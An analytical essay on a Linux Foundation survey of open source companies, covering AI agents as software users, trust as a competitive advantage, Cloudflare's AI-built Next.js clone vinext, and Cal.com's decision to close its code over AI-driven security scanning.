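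### The forecast that agents will favour open source

Matthieu Lavergne, the Serena partner who co-wrote the survey report, expects agents to become the largest users of open source and to choose "what is open, proven and trusted", as quoted by Slashdot. He invests in open source companies, so he gains if others share that view. He was already advocating for such companies in 2025, when he said that the report's first edition "flips the narrative" for founders who had long had to defend their business model. The evidence for the claims in his forecast varies.

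Agents will probably become the largest users, if they aren't already. Koren and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, who said in September 2025 that Claude wrote 70 to 90% of the company's code. The economists and the investor agree about who the users will be but disagree about whether anybody will pay. In the model, if agents accounted for 90% of use and brought in no income, 77% of income would have to be protected for developers to start as many projects as before. That is a little less than the 84% needed when agents account for 70% of use, because building also becomes cheaper.

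Agents have good reasons to choose open software. They can install an open package in seconds, without an account or approval from a purchasing department, and read the source code when the documentation is unclear. Bleasel cites Willison's argument that AI finally makes it practical for ordinary users to fix open source programs themselves. But agents can also use open packages without anyone paying for them. And when agents write small functions themselves instead of installing a package, no package gains a user.

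The word "proven" is harder to assess. AI models learn from existing code, so a tool with ten years of public examples should have an advantage over one released last month. This would help the established companies in the survey and hurt new ones, whose tools may be hard to get into training data before they have users. Agents would also favour tools that were popular when their model was trained, which may not be the best ones now.

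RedMonk's *Why ChatGPT Recommends Your Competitor* (2026) is an interview with Adam DuVander, a marketing consultant who tracks which developer tools ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini recommend. It reports that their recommendations often differ. The models should agree more often if they simply recommended the most proven tool. The interview also covers ways companies can make their products easier for AI systems to find, such as improving documentation. DuVander has a professional interest in that advice, but if it works, agents' choices partly reflect marketing.

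Recommendations are also only indirect evidence about what agents install. A coding agent in an existing project has to work with the tools already there, and it can try a package and drop it if a test fails. A better experiment for checking Lavergne's claim would give several agents the same tasks in empty projects, without naming any tool, and record what they install over hundreds of attempts. It would have to include closed products as well known as the open ones, because otherwise a preference for popular tools would look like a preference for open source.

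The companies that make coding agents may also influence these choices. Anthropic owns Bun, and OpenAI has announced a deal for Astral, which makes the Python tools uv and Ruff. Both companies could steer their agents towards their own tools while keeping the code open. This is only a possibility, but hosting platforms already openly recommend their own software.

For example, Bleasel reports that Cloudflare now recommends vinext, its own rebuild of the web toolkit Next.js, as the default way to run Next.js sites on its platform. An agent that follows Cloudflare's documentation will probably install vinext, even though Next.js has been in use for much longer.

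### Companies that already charge for agents' use

Lavergne's forecast is most convincing for companies that host their software. Supabase, for example, can charge for a database whether a person or an agent created it. Bleasel's source for Supabase's AI-created databases is a June 2026 TechCrunch report about the company doubling its valuation to $10 billion in eight months. Investors' willingness to pay that much doesn't prove that the databases are profitable, but it does show that Serena isn't alone in betting on agents.

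How coding agents affect a company's income depends on what it charges for. Suppose a customer with 20 developers pays $1,000 a month, either as $50 per developer or as a fee for each request. If the customer halves its team while agents triple its requests, the company earns $500 a month with per-developer pricing and $3,000 with per-request pricing. The company has to pay for more computing power to handle the extra requests, but with per-request pricing its income grows with use.

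A company could also try to charge agents for reading its documentation (RedMonk's interview with Kozlov discusses payment for content). This would be risky for an open source company, because an agent that meets a paywall can read a competitor's free documentation instead.

Tailwind had little of this kind to sell because its toolkit becomes part of the customer's own website. An agent that uses the toolkit doesn't rent a server from Tailwind or send requests that the company could count.

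## Why companies name trust, not code, as their main advantage

When the foundation asked founders what sets their companies apart, 57% (about 128 people, if all 225 answered) named brand recognition and trust. The announcement, as Slashdot quotes it, puts this answer "well ahead of" enterprise features, integrations and community size. It gives no percentages for those three, so the size of the lead is unclear.

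The announcement also leaves unclear how many answers each person could choose. Its summary refers to a "top competitive advantage", which suggests one answer each. If so, more founders picked trust than all the other answers combined. The later passage only mentions what companies "name", which would also fit a question that allowed several answers. In that case, a founder who chose trust may have valued the product's features just as highly.

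The ranking suggests that founders think their reputation matters more than their extra features, which is a narrower claim than "Brand and Trust, Not Code", the phrase in the Linux Foundation's headline. The code itself isn't among the four ranked answers. If the survey didn't offer that option, no founder rejected it. Even if it did, founders had a good reason to pass over it, because competitors can download the open part of the product, so it gives a company no advantage over them. Two of the lower-ranked answers, enterprise features and integrations, consist largely of code.

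The top answer combines trust and recognition, which are different things. Many developers may know a product and distrust it, and a bank may trust a small supplier that few people have heard of. On its page for the report, the Linux Foundation advises companies to put "community trust and recognition" first, which sounds more like the opinion of developers than of the executives who sign contracts. Founders were also judging their own companies, and they rarely learn why a customer chose a competitor.

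### How trust earns money

A company that buys a backup program can't easily judge what matters most about it: whether it is secure, how quickly the supplier will repair faults, and whether the supplier will still exist in five years. A trial only shows how the program works now. Few buyers read published code, though it should help them judge. The Linux Foundation's *The State of Global Open Source 2025* (2025) reports that 28% of surveyed organisations reviewed source code by hand before adopting an open source component, and 31% used automated security tests. More organisations (44%) looked at how active the project's community was, which takes a few minutes and gives only a rough idea of how well people maintain the project.

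Most buyers therefore rely on the supplier's record, which lets a trusted supplier charge more. Suppose a bank is comparing the paid edition from Heron, the fictional backup company, at $20,000 a year, with a copy from an unknown supplier at $5,000. A serious failure, such as a fault that the supplier doesn't repair in time, would cost the bank $500,000. The bank estimates the yearly chance of such a failure at 1% with Heron and 6% with the unknown supplier. Adding the expected loss to the price gives $25,000 for Heron and $35,000 for the copy, so the bank considers Heron cheaper overall, even at four times the price.

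In general, the most that a trusted supplier can charge on top of an unknown rival's price is

(*u* − *t*) × *L*,

where *u* and *t* are the chances of failure that the buyer expects from the unknown and the trusted supplier, and *L* is the loss from a failure. For the bank, this comes to $25,000 a year. For a hobbyist who would lose $2,000, it is only $100. Trust is worth most to a company whose customers have a lot to lose.

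The cost of writing code doesn't appear in this formula. If AI allowed the unknown supplier to give its copy away, the bank would still expect it to cost $30,000 a year in failures, and would stay with Heron. Cheap inspection would threaten Heron more. If an AI system could examine the copy and convince the bank that the risk was 2%, the bank would expect the free copy to cost $10,000, and Heron would have to cut its price to $5,000 to match it. Heron would still keep some of its advantage, because an inspection can't show who will repair the program three years from now.

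A good record also gives a supplier something to lose. Heron has $2.1 million a year left after direct costs. Suppose it could save $300,000 a year by dropping its security checks, but a serious flaw would then drive away a fifth of its business. That would lose it $420,000 a year, so dropping the checks would be a bad decision if a flaw was likely to come out soon. A new supplier with no customers has no such business to lose, so the bank has reason to trust Heron's promises more than the same promises from a new supplier.

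Trust takes years to build, so a young company needs other protection in the meantime. Rand Hindi, chief executive of the French cryptography company Zama, says in the 2025 edition by Boysel and colleagues that Zama had to publish its technology because nobody would have trusted it otherwise. But Zama also filed patents to prevent direct copying. Hindi expected that by the time competitors found a way around the patents, the company would have a strong brand and many ways to reach customers. Other young companies have relied on the time it takes a rival to write a similar program. AI shortens that time, so the 57% may reflect an advantage that established companies already have and newer ones will find harder to acquire.

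### What Cloudflare reproduced when it rebuilt Next.js

Vercel gives away Next.js, a toolkit for building websites, and earns its money by hosting the sites people build with it. Cloudflare competes with Vercel for that hosting business. In February 2026, a Cloudflare engineer and an AI model wrote vinext, Cloudflare's replacement for Next.js, in one week (Steve Faulkner, *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, 2026). The AI use cost about $1,100. Adding a week's pay for an engineer, at Heron's rate of $150,000 a year, would bring the total to only about $4,000.

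Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the work with Anthropic's Claude, and AI then wrote almost every line. Vinext provides the same functions that developers use in Next.js, such as matching web addresses to pages, preparing pages on the server and storing finished pages for reuse. But it replaces Turbopack, the tool Next.js uses to turn source code into a finished site, with Vite, an existing open source tool. The first version covered 94% of the functions in Next.js 16, and more than 2,000 automated tests checked it. In Cloudflare's own early measurements, it built sites up to four times faster than Next.js and, in the best case, sent browsers less than half as much code.

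The $1,100 price depended on work that other people had already done. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who thought Cloudflare could never have built vinext without Next.js's own tests, and concluded that good documentation makes a program easier to clone. Another commenter's rough guess was that 95% of vinext came from Vite, which people wrote.

Other projects support the point about tests. In October 2026, agents run by the developer Theo Browne translated the compiler for the TypeScript language from Go into Rust, and the new version passed nearly all of the official tests, according to Bleasel. In February, the makers of tldraw, a drawing tool, had suggested that they might hide their tests to prevent this kind of rebuilding. They later said they were mostly joking and kept the tests public.

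Vinext hadn't had years of scrutiny. One commenter in InfoQ's account pointed out that no human could have read all the code in a week. In vinext's first public week, Vercel reported seven security flaws and the security company Hacktron found 24, though the two lists may overlap. One flaw leaked sessions between requests, which could let one visitor see information meant for another. Vercel had a commercial reason to look for faults in a competitor's product, and Next.js has had serious flaws of its own, so the counts don't prove that vinext was less secure. But the flaws show that a program can pass more than 2,000 tests and still have dangerous faults, because each test covers only a problem that somebody thought of.

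Cloudflare told readers that vinext was experimental, but also said customers were already using it on live sites. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* complained that the warning came midway through the announcement, but still compared the project to an earthquake because of how Cloudflare had built it. Vinext has since reached version 1.0, and agents check the newest test version of Next.js every day for changes to carry over. Cloudflare can now follow Next.js closely at low cost, but people at Vercel still decide how Next.js will change.

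### Was code ever the source of value?

Bleasel uses vinext to support his argument that the value of open source lies outside the code. In his view, people trust an open source program because other people have read it, and a rebuilt version lacks those readers. A copy also starts with the code as it stood on one day, while the original's community keeps repairing it. He considers this continuing work the one source of value that a fork can't reproduce at all.

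The flaws in vinext's first week and its continued reliance on the Next.js team fit his account, but the same case is also the best objection to it. Cloudflare had been free to copy Next.js for years, but an exact copy would have been little use because it would have included the build system Cloudflare wanted to get away from. Cloudflare needed a program that behaved like Next.js but was easy to run on its own servers. Writing one by hand would have been a large project, and the right to copy the original did not reduce the work. The code itself may never have protected Vercel's hosting business, but the difficulty of writing a compatible alternative helped protect it until AI made that work easier.

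The licence doesn't require Cloudflare to pay Vercel for the work Vinext depends on, so that dependence is also less reassuring than it seems. If many sites move, Vercel will keep paying the people who design Next.js while Cloudflare collects the hosting fees. Bleasel is right that these people are valuable, but Vercel may not be the company that earns money from their work.

Trust doesn't necessarily favour the original developer, either. A bank that would never run a copy made by a stranger in a week might well run Cloudflare's, since it may already depend on Cloudflare for other services. In the Heron example, if the unknown supplier with its 6% risk were replaced by a well-known company whose risk the bank puts at 1%, Heron could charge no more than its rival. A good reputation therefore protects an open source company less against large technology companies, which often have a stronger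 brand, than against newcomers.

Bleasel thinks companies that offer a cheaper, open version of a product people dislike are vulnerable, because an AI-made copy can appeal to customers in the same way. Cal.com used to be his favourite example of such a company. In the 2025 edition, its co-founder Bailey Pumfleet acknowledged that somebody might always copy the code, and said a strong brand mattered for that reason. Less than a year later, Cal.com closed its code, though it gave security as the reason.

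### What investors paid for

Company valuations are another way to check the founders' answer. In the 2025 edition, Boysel and colleagues found that open source companies had a median valuation of $1.3 billion when they listed on the stock market, compared with $171 million for closed source ones. For acquired companies, the medians were $482 million and $34 million. They compared the groups using the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the companies by value and measures whether one group tends to rank higher. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for stock market listings about three times in a million.

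The gap applies to a narrower group than the report's summary suggests. According to the note beside the charts, the comparison covered only American infrastructure software companies founded after 2018. This is hard to reconcile with the report's finding that open source companies took eight years to list. A company founded in 2019 would typically list in 2027, but the data end in 2024. Either the comparison relies on a few unusually quick companies, or the note means something else, such as listings since 2018.

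The choice of companies could also have widened the gap. Only 12% of the venture-funded open source companies had been sold or gone public, and the medians describe only those. The researchers also defined open source companies broadly, including those whose products had one meaningful open component. People are more likely to know about such a component if the company became successful, so an obscure company with a similar component could easily have ended up in the closed source group. That would make open source look more valuable than it is.

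Even a perfect comparison would not explain why open source companies are worth more. Boysel and colleagues address that question more directly by comparing valuations with GitHub activity across 788 funding rounds at 593 open source companies between June 2022 and May 2025. They calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if ranking the companies by number of contributors gives the same order as ranking them by valuation, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

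| Measure of the company's projects | First round | Second and third rounds | Fourth round and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality Score | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Number of contributors | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Number of contributing organisations | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Frequency of commits | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Number of dependent projects | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Number of recent releases | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

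The Criticality Score, from the Open Source Security Foundation, estimates how important a project is to other software. It combines measures such as the project's age, its contributors and the number of other projects that depend on it.

In the first round, all of these correlations are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the two rankings have in common, which is less than 3% for every measure. *"The Open Source Payoff" report by Serene Capital*, a post on the forum of the Indian open source organisation FOSS United, cites a related result from Serena's original version of the study. Up to 35% of infrastructure companies raised large seed rounds with little or no significant activity on GitHub. Early investors evidently paid for other things, such as the founders or the size of the market.

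The correlations are stronger in later rounds, but even the 0.41 for contributors leaves about 83% of the variation in the valuation ranking unexplained. That correlation may also have little to do with trust, because a company with 300 engineers will usually have more contributors and a higher valuation than one with 30, even if neither has had outside help. Money also brings in contributors, whose numbers rose by 27% after funding rounds. The number of contributing organisations is better evidence of outside interest, because a company's own staff normally count as one organisation. Its correlation with valuation is almost as high.

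Boysel and colleagues also tested GitHub stars, which are probably the closest of their measures to brand recognition, since anyone who has heard of a project can give it one. They trained statistical models to predict valuations in 965 funding rounds. The simplest model used only the number of public code repositories a company had. Adding stars made the explained share of the variation 2.3 times as large, compared with 3.3 times for adding the Criticality Score instead and 3.5 times for adding both. The explained share could still be small despite these ratios. If the simplest model explained 5% of the variation, the one with the Criticality Score would explain about 17%.

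Investors' valuations therefore tracked how much people used and worked on a project more closely than how famous it was. This seems to conflict with the founders' ranking, which put community size well behind brand recognition and trust. Both results could be right if companies earn trust through use. Developers take a risk when they build a product on somebody else's code, so thousands of them doing it is better evidence of trust than thousands of stars. But the 2025 edition doesn't measure trust directly, so it can't show whether the founders were right.

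### What buyers say they want

Customers know better than founders why they buy, and many say they use open source to stay independent of suppliers. OpenLogic's *2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026) is based on an anonymous survey of 712 users of open source software, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these users, 55% named avoiding vendor lock-in as a leading reason for using open source. Lock-in means that leaving a supplier would cost so much that a customer stays despite poor service or higher prices.

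The share had been about 33% a year earlier. Concern about lock-in was more common in the European Union and Britain, at 63%, than in the United States, at 51%, according to Perforce (2026), which owns OpenLogic. Having more European respondents probably doesn't explain the rise, since even the American figure is far above the previous year's total. The Eclipse Foundation, in *Open source has won. Now comes the hard part*, concludes that organisations now choose open source more for control than for savings. The foundation helped produce the survey, and OpenLogic sells support as an independent supplier, so both benefit from the concern about lock-in.

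A customer who wants to be able to leave relies only partly on the supplier's reputation. Open code reduces the damage if that trust is misplaced, because the customer can keep the program and hire another company to repair it. Openness may help a company win cautious customers, but it also limits how much they will pay for trust. If open code reduces the bank's loss in a serious failure from $500,000 to $200,000, for example, the extra amount Heron can charge for its reputation falls from $25,000 to $10,000 a year. Since the copy costs $5,000, Heron could then charge no more than $15,000, instead of the $20,000 it asks now.

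OpenLogic asked why organisations use open source at all, and a bank could choose it to avoid lock-in but still pick a supplier by reputation. The Linux Foundation's 2025 global survey is more useful because it covered what organisations expect from the people who support their software. It found that 71% expected quick replies, 53% expected guarantees of long-term support and 47% expected rapid security patches for software in live use. Buyers can't inspect any of these in advance, so a supplier's record should matter a great deal to them.

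That supports the founders' answer, but it doesn't show that buyers prefer the company that wrote the program. AWS can also promise long-term support, and it is less likely to go out of business than a company with 20 employees. A buyer may also care more about the penalties in the contract than about which company it is with.

Researchers could test the founders' view more directly by showing purchasing managers pairs of fictional offers and recording which they choose. The offers would differ in price, in the supplier's age and size, and in whether the supplier wrote the program or rebuilt it with AI. Some of the rebuilt programs would come with an independent security audit. If managers still chose the original at a much higher price when the copy had a good audit, the original developer's reputation would be valuable even in a market full of cheap copies. If the audit removed most of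 the price difference, AI that checks code would be a bigger threat to companies that depend on trust than AI that writes code.

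## Whether companies publish more or less of their code

Most companies in the survey seem to be publishing about as much of their code as before. In the extracts on Slashdot, the Linux Foundation says AI has left strategy "mostly unchanged", and that companies that did adapt were nearly twice as likely to open more of their core product as to become more closed. If customers mainly pay for trust, a company can publish more of its code without losing much income. But AI can copy public code and search it for security flaws, which is a reason to publish less.

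### How many companies changed course

The foundation's summaries give this result only as a ratio, which could be based on a hundred companies or on twenty. The table below illustrates this with assumed figures in the first column. The other columns are calculated from a ratio of nearly two to one among 225 companies.

| Companies that changed nothing (assumed) | Opened more | Closed more | Range for the share that opened more |
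|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74 | 38 | 57% to 75% |
| 75% | 37 | 19 | 54% to 78% |
| 90% | 15 | 8 | 46% to 85% |

*The range is the margin of error for a random sample, as a share of the companies that changed.*

If three quarters of the companies changed nothing, only 16% of the whole sample opened more of their code and 8% closed more. If nine tenths changed nothing, chance could explain why more companies opened code than closed it. The real shares could be even smaller, because a company that only raised its prices in response to AI would also count as having changed its strategy.

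The Linux Foundation also words the result in different ways. The summary of its announcement compares companies that "opened up their core product" with those that closed it, while its web page for the report contrasts opening the core with "locking it down". A founder who kept one new feature private might agree that the company had become more closed, but not that it had locked down its product. A founder who made one small paid feature free could count as having opened more. AI also helps companies write more code of every kind, so a company could publish more features than before while the free share of its product shrinks.

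### The choices open to a company

| Choice | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish more features | Rivals that attract users with a fuller free version | Income from customers who paid for those features |
| Keep new features private | Rivals and customers who would use them without paying | A less attractive free product |
| Change the licence | Rivals that sell a hosted copy of the code | Goodwill, and possibly a fork |
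| Withhold the tests | Quick rebuilding of the product with AI | Outside developers' ability to check their changes |
| Refuse outside contributions | Hours of reviewing poor changes | Free fixes and contact with possible employees |
| Close the source | Attackers and rivals who study the code | Outside reviewers, and customers who want to be able to leave |

A company can't withdraw a licence it has already granted. If it changes the terms, the new ones apply only to later versions, and anyone with the last open version can keep using it and fork it. The company also needs permission to relicense code that outsiders wrote. Many companies ask contributors to sign an agreement that grants this permission in advance.

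Some of these choices are hard to describe as opening or closing. tldraw, which makes the drawing tool of the same name, accepts bug reports but no outside code. Other projects have made the same choice, probably because of the high share of low-quality AI contributions that maintainers report. The public can still read the code, so a founder who refuses contributions could reasonably answer in the survey that the product is as open as before.

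### Earlier disputes with cloud providers

Companies used to restrict their code mainly because cloud providers were selling hosted versions of it. Elastic gave up its open source licence in 2021, and AWS responded by starting the OpenSearch fork. In 2023, HashiCorp moved its products, including the server setup tool Terraform, to the Business Source License, which lets people read and change the code but restricts its use in competing products. Each version becomes open source after a few years. Developers forked Terraform within weeks and called the result OpenTofu (Trend Reader, 2026). Redis, a database company, restricted its licence in 2024, and developers backed by AWS and Google started a fork called Valkey.

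Elastic and Redis later returned to open source by offering their software under the AGPL. By then the forks had their own developers and users, who had little reason to come back.

The Linux Foundation, which published the survey, hosts OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey. AWS, one of the survey's sponsors, helps develop OpenSearch and Valkey. Both organizations therefore have some interest in showing that companies prefer to keep their code open.

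A stricter licence could stop AWS from hosting new versions of Elastic's program, but it may not stop a rival whose AI agent rebuilds the program without using its code.

### tldraw's proposal to hide its tests

In February 2026, tldraw proposed moving its automated tests to a private repository, where AI agents could not use them to rebuild the product. Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, took the plan at face value and linked it to Cloudflare's rebuild of Next.js. He wrote that a comprehensive set of tests was now enough to rebuild an open source library from scratch, possibly in another programming language.

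tldraw had also posted a proposal to translate its source code into Traditional Chinese, which was plainly a joke. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, later said the proposal about the tests was mostly a joke too, and Bleasel reports that they never moved. The episode shows that developers were worried about rebuilding, but tldraw isn't an example of a company that closed part of its work because of AI.

Companies can still keep their tests private. The developers of SQLite publish all of the database's code but keep one of their most thorough sets of tests proprietary, and did so long before coding agents existed. A company that starts doing this now would get weaker protection, because rivals could use the tests from older versions, or run the original program, record what it does and have an agent write new tests from the recordings. Private tests would mainly hurt outside contributors, who would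 lose the quickest way to check whether a repair had broken something else.

### Why Cal.com closed its code

The scheduling company Cal.com closed its source code on 14 April 2026 after five years as an open source business. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, co-founder Bailey Pumfleet gave security as the only reason. He argued that finding a flaw used to take a skilled attacker a lot of time, but AI can now search a whole public codebase systematically. He compared publishing the code to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". Cal.com had also found that different AI security products reported different flaws, so it could not reliably tell when its software was safe.

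Cal.com had some reason to be afraid. In January, three months before it closed its code, Gecko Security announced that its AI had found serious flaws in Cal.com's hosted service that could have let an attacker take over accounts, according to the blog WhyOps. The announcement is not evidence that Gecko needed the source code to find them.

Pumfleet's example was a 27-year-old flaw in an open source operating system. AI had written working attacks for it within hours. Rudra (2026), in *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"*, identifies the system as OpenBSD and the AI as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and notes that the flaw has since been repaired. The example supports both sides. The code was public for 27 years and nobody reported the flaw, which suggests that human readers provide less protection than open source advocates often claim. But the AI's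 discovery also led to the repair.

Cal.com kept part of its product open by releasing a free edition, Cal.diy, under the MIT licence. It includes personal scheduling, calendar connections and video calls, but lacks the team accounts, central logins and automated workflows that organisations tend to pay for. Its documentation recommends it only for personal use, and Cal.com doesn't officially support it. The code behind the paid edition is now private. It was previously "source-available", as AlternativeTo's *Cal.com is going closed source* puts it, meaning that people could read it but needed a commercial licence to use it.

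### How critics replied

FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* (2026) calls the decision "security through obscurity", an old and often criticised practice that relies on attackers not knowing how a system works. It also cites an article by Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux developer CIQ, about a test in which Mark Russinovich of Microsoft gave an AI model the machine instructions of a 1986 Apple IIe program without the source. The model worked out what the program did and found a bug in it.

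This test matters more for software that customers install than for Cal.com's hosted service. The model had the complete program, whereas Cal.com's most sensitive code runs on its own servers, so outsiders can see only the code that runs in a browser and the server's responses.

Other critics doubted that security was the real reason. Discourse (2026), which makes open source forum software, suggested that companies close their code to escape competitors, investors' questions and arguments with their communities, and then call it a security measure. In a forum thread titled *Discourse is Not Going Closed Source*, one user accused Cal.com of building an insecure application and hiding it instead of fixing it.

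The terms of Cal.diy are some evidence against the theory about competitors. Cal.com's free code used to be under the AGPL, which requires a rival that runs a changed version as a service to share its changes. Cal.diy uses the MIT licence, which has no such condition, so a rival can now more easily build the code into a closed product. But the features Cal.com kept are probably the ones that bring in most of the money. The company also says it hopes to return to open source one day. If AI scanning becomes reliable and Cal.com stays closed anyway, the business explanation will look more likely.

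### Whether hiding code keeps attackers out

Discourse mainly argues that AI helps defenders as much as attackers. About 22,000 communities use its software, and the company scans the code with AI before each release. One agent examines hundreds of parts of the program one at a time and lists possible flaws. For each possible flaw, another agent has to write a test that demonstrates it in a working copy of Discourse. People review only the flaws that have been demonstrated, usually with a proposed fix included in the report. One monthly release included fixes for 50 security issues found this way.

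A small company can afford AI scans. Discourse estimated in April that a full scan would cost about $2,000 at normal prices, or $50 on a subscription that AI companies subsidise. Monthly scans at normal prices would cost about $24,000 a year. Discourse had spent tens of thousands of dollars the year before on reviews by outside firms, and it considered the AI scans significantly better.

Discourse's own team ran the scans that led to the 50 repairs, and Cal.com can run the same scans on its private code, so the repairs don't show that public code is safer. Public code has an advantage only if outsiders find and report flaws that the company would have missed.

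Suppose a program has 50 serious flaws, each scan of the code finds 80% of the remaining flaws, and an attacker who can't see the code finds 20%. If the company scans once and repairs everything it finds, ten flaws remain. An attacker would find eight of them with the code and two without it, so closing the code helps a great deal. If the code is public and outsiders scan it twice more and report the results, on average only 0.4 flaws remain, and an attacker will probably find nothing. The open program is then safer than the closed one. But the closed company could also pay about $4,000 for two more scans, which would make its program safer than the open one.

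These figures are invented, and real scans are likely to miss some of the same difficult flaws. Still, the example suggests that cheap scanning weakens both arguments, because a company depends less on volunteers to find flaws and gains less from hiding code that has few left.

Rudra argues for openness by citing Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two flaws in open source software that outside researchers discovered. But Heartbleed had been in public code for about two years before researchers found it, and Log4Shell for about eight. Outsiders may take a long time to find a flaw, and they don't have to report it to the company first.

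In May, Pumfleet debated the question with Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the network security company Tailscale. The transcript is on Pennarun's blog (apenwarr, *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, 2026). Pumfleet complained that he could not test whether Mythos would break his product, because Anthropic was offering the model only to selected organisations. He also feared that a Chinese company would release a similar model for anyone to download. Pennarun was more hopeful. He said most software has never had a security review, but AI can now check every change, so software should become harder to attack over time. He thought holding Mythos back had given defenders a chance to repair their programs first.

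Pennarun also expected the best models to become more expensive, which would favour companies with money, whether attacking or defending. He advised people who build small tools for themselves to keep them off the public internet. Cal.com can't do that, because its customers use it to take bookings from strangers.

Unequal access to AI models is a better argument for Cal.com's decision than the claim that AI finds flaws quickly. If attackers had a stronger model than the company, they could find flaws that its own scans would miss. But open projects were also among the first to benefit from Mythos. OpenUK's *Security and Vendor response* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its tools had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open source projects. A company with private code would have had to arrange such a scan itself.

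OpenUK warns that AI and security companies largely report these numbers themselves and count different things. Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open source software, recorded 18,016 cases among its customers in one quarter, but they came from 886 distinct flaws, or about 20 cases per flaw, because many customers use the same package. Neither company's figure measures how many flaws attackers have used, which would be better evidence of whether publishing code has become too dangerous.

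The answer also depends on who runs the software. Discourse can fix all the forums it hosts within hours. Customers who run their own copies often take longer, and until they update, an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the public code. AI makes that comparison faster. Closing the source would make it harder, though an attacker could still compare the installed programs. A company that publishes its code and has many such customers therefore has to get fixes to them quickly, which may be harder than finding the flaws.

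### Reasons to publish more

The survey was anonymous, so its results don't identify the companies that opened more of their product. Discourse kept its code open but didn't open more of it. Cloudflare published more code in 2026, including vinext, its replacement for Next.js, but it isn't a commercial open source company because its main business is a closed hosting service.

Cloudflare's reason could still apply to companies in the survey. Bleasel sees vinext as a way to win hosting customers, because more people will pay Cloudflare to run a site if it is free and easy to build one that runs well there. A database company with a managed cloud service could likewise publish features to win customers for that service.

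Publishing a paid feature costs a company less when customers can use AI to build it themselves. Heron, the fictional backup company, earns $1.0 million a year from 50 customers who pay for its private features. If it published those features and all 50 stopped paying, it would need about 150 new cloud customers to replace the income, since each brings in $6,500 a year after server rental. If 20 of the 50 were going to build the features themselves anyway, publishing would cost Heron only the other $600,000, which about 90 new cloud customers would replace. That is still a lot for a company with 200 cloud customers, and a company with no cloud service would have no obvious way to recover the money.

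Opening more code can also bring in help. Discourse says OpenAI and Anthropic offer subscriptions to many open source companies and contributors, and WhyOps reports that a group of large technology and AI companies gave $12.5 million in March to improve open source security. Fully open code also gives customers who worry about lock-in a reason to prefer a product. Widely used projects get all of these benefits more easily, so an unknown company could publish everything and gain very little.

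### Companies that may be missing from the count

The survey could have missed companies that had closed all their code, because the Linux Foundation asked about a company's open source project and they would have had none to describe. A closed company that opened its product, however, would have become eligible. Cal.com could still have answered for Cal.diy.

A small number of missing companies could change the result. In the illustration where 37 companies opened more of their code and 19 closed more, adding 18 that had closed theirs completely would make the two groups equal. Where the split is 15 to eight, adding seven would be enough. Timing could also matter, because a founder who answered in April and closed the code in August would still be counted as having changed nothing.

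Researchers could measure this without asking founders. They could check which of the repositories the foundation tracked for its 2025 edition have since become private or changed licence, and which paid features have moved into the public code. This would cover companies that no longer answer surveys about open source, but it couldn't show whether AI caused each change.
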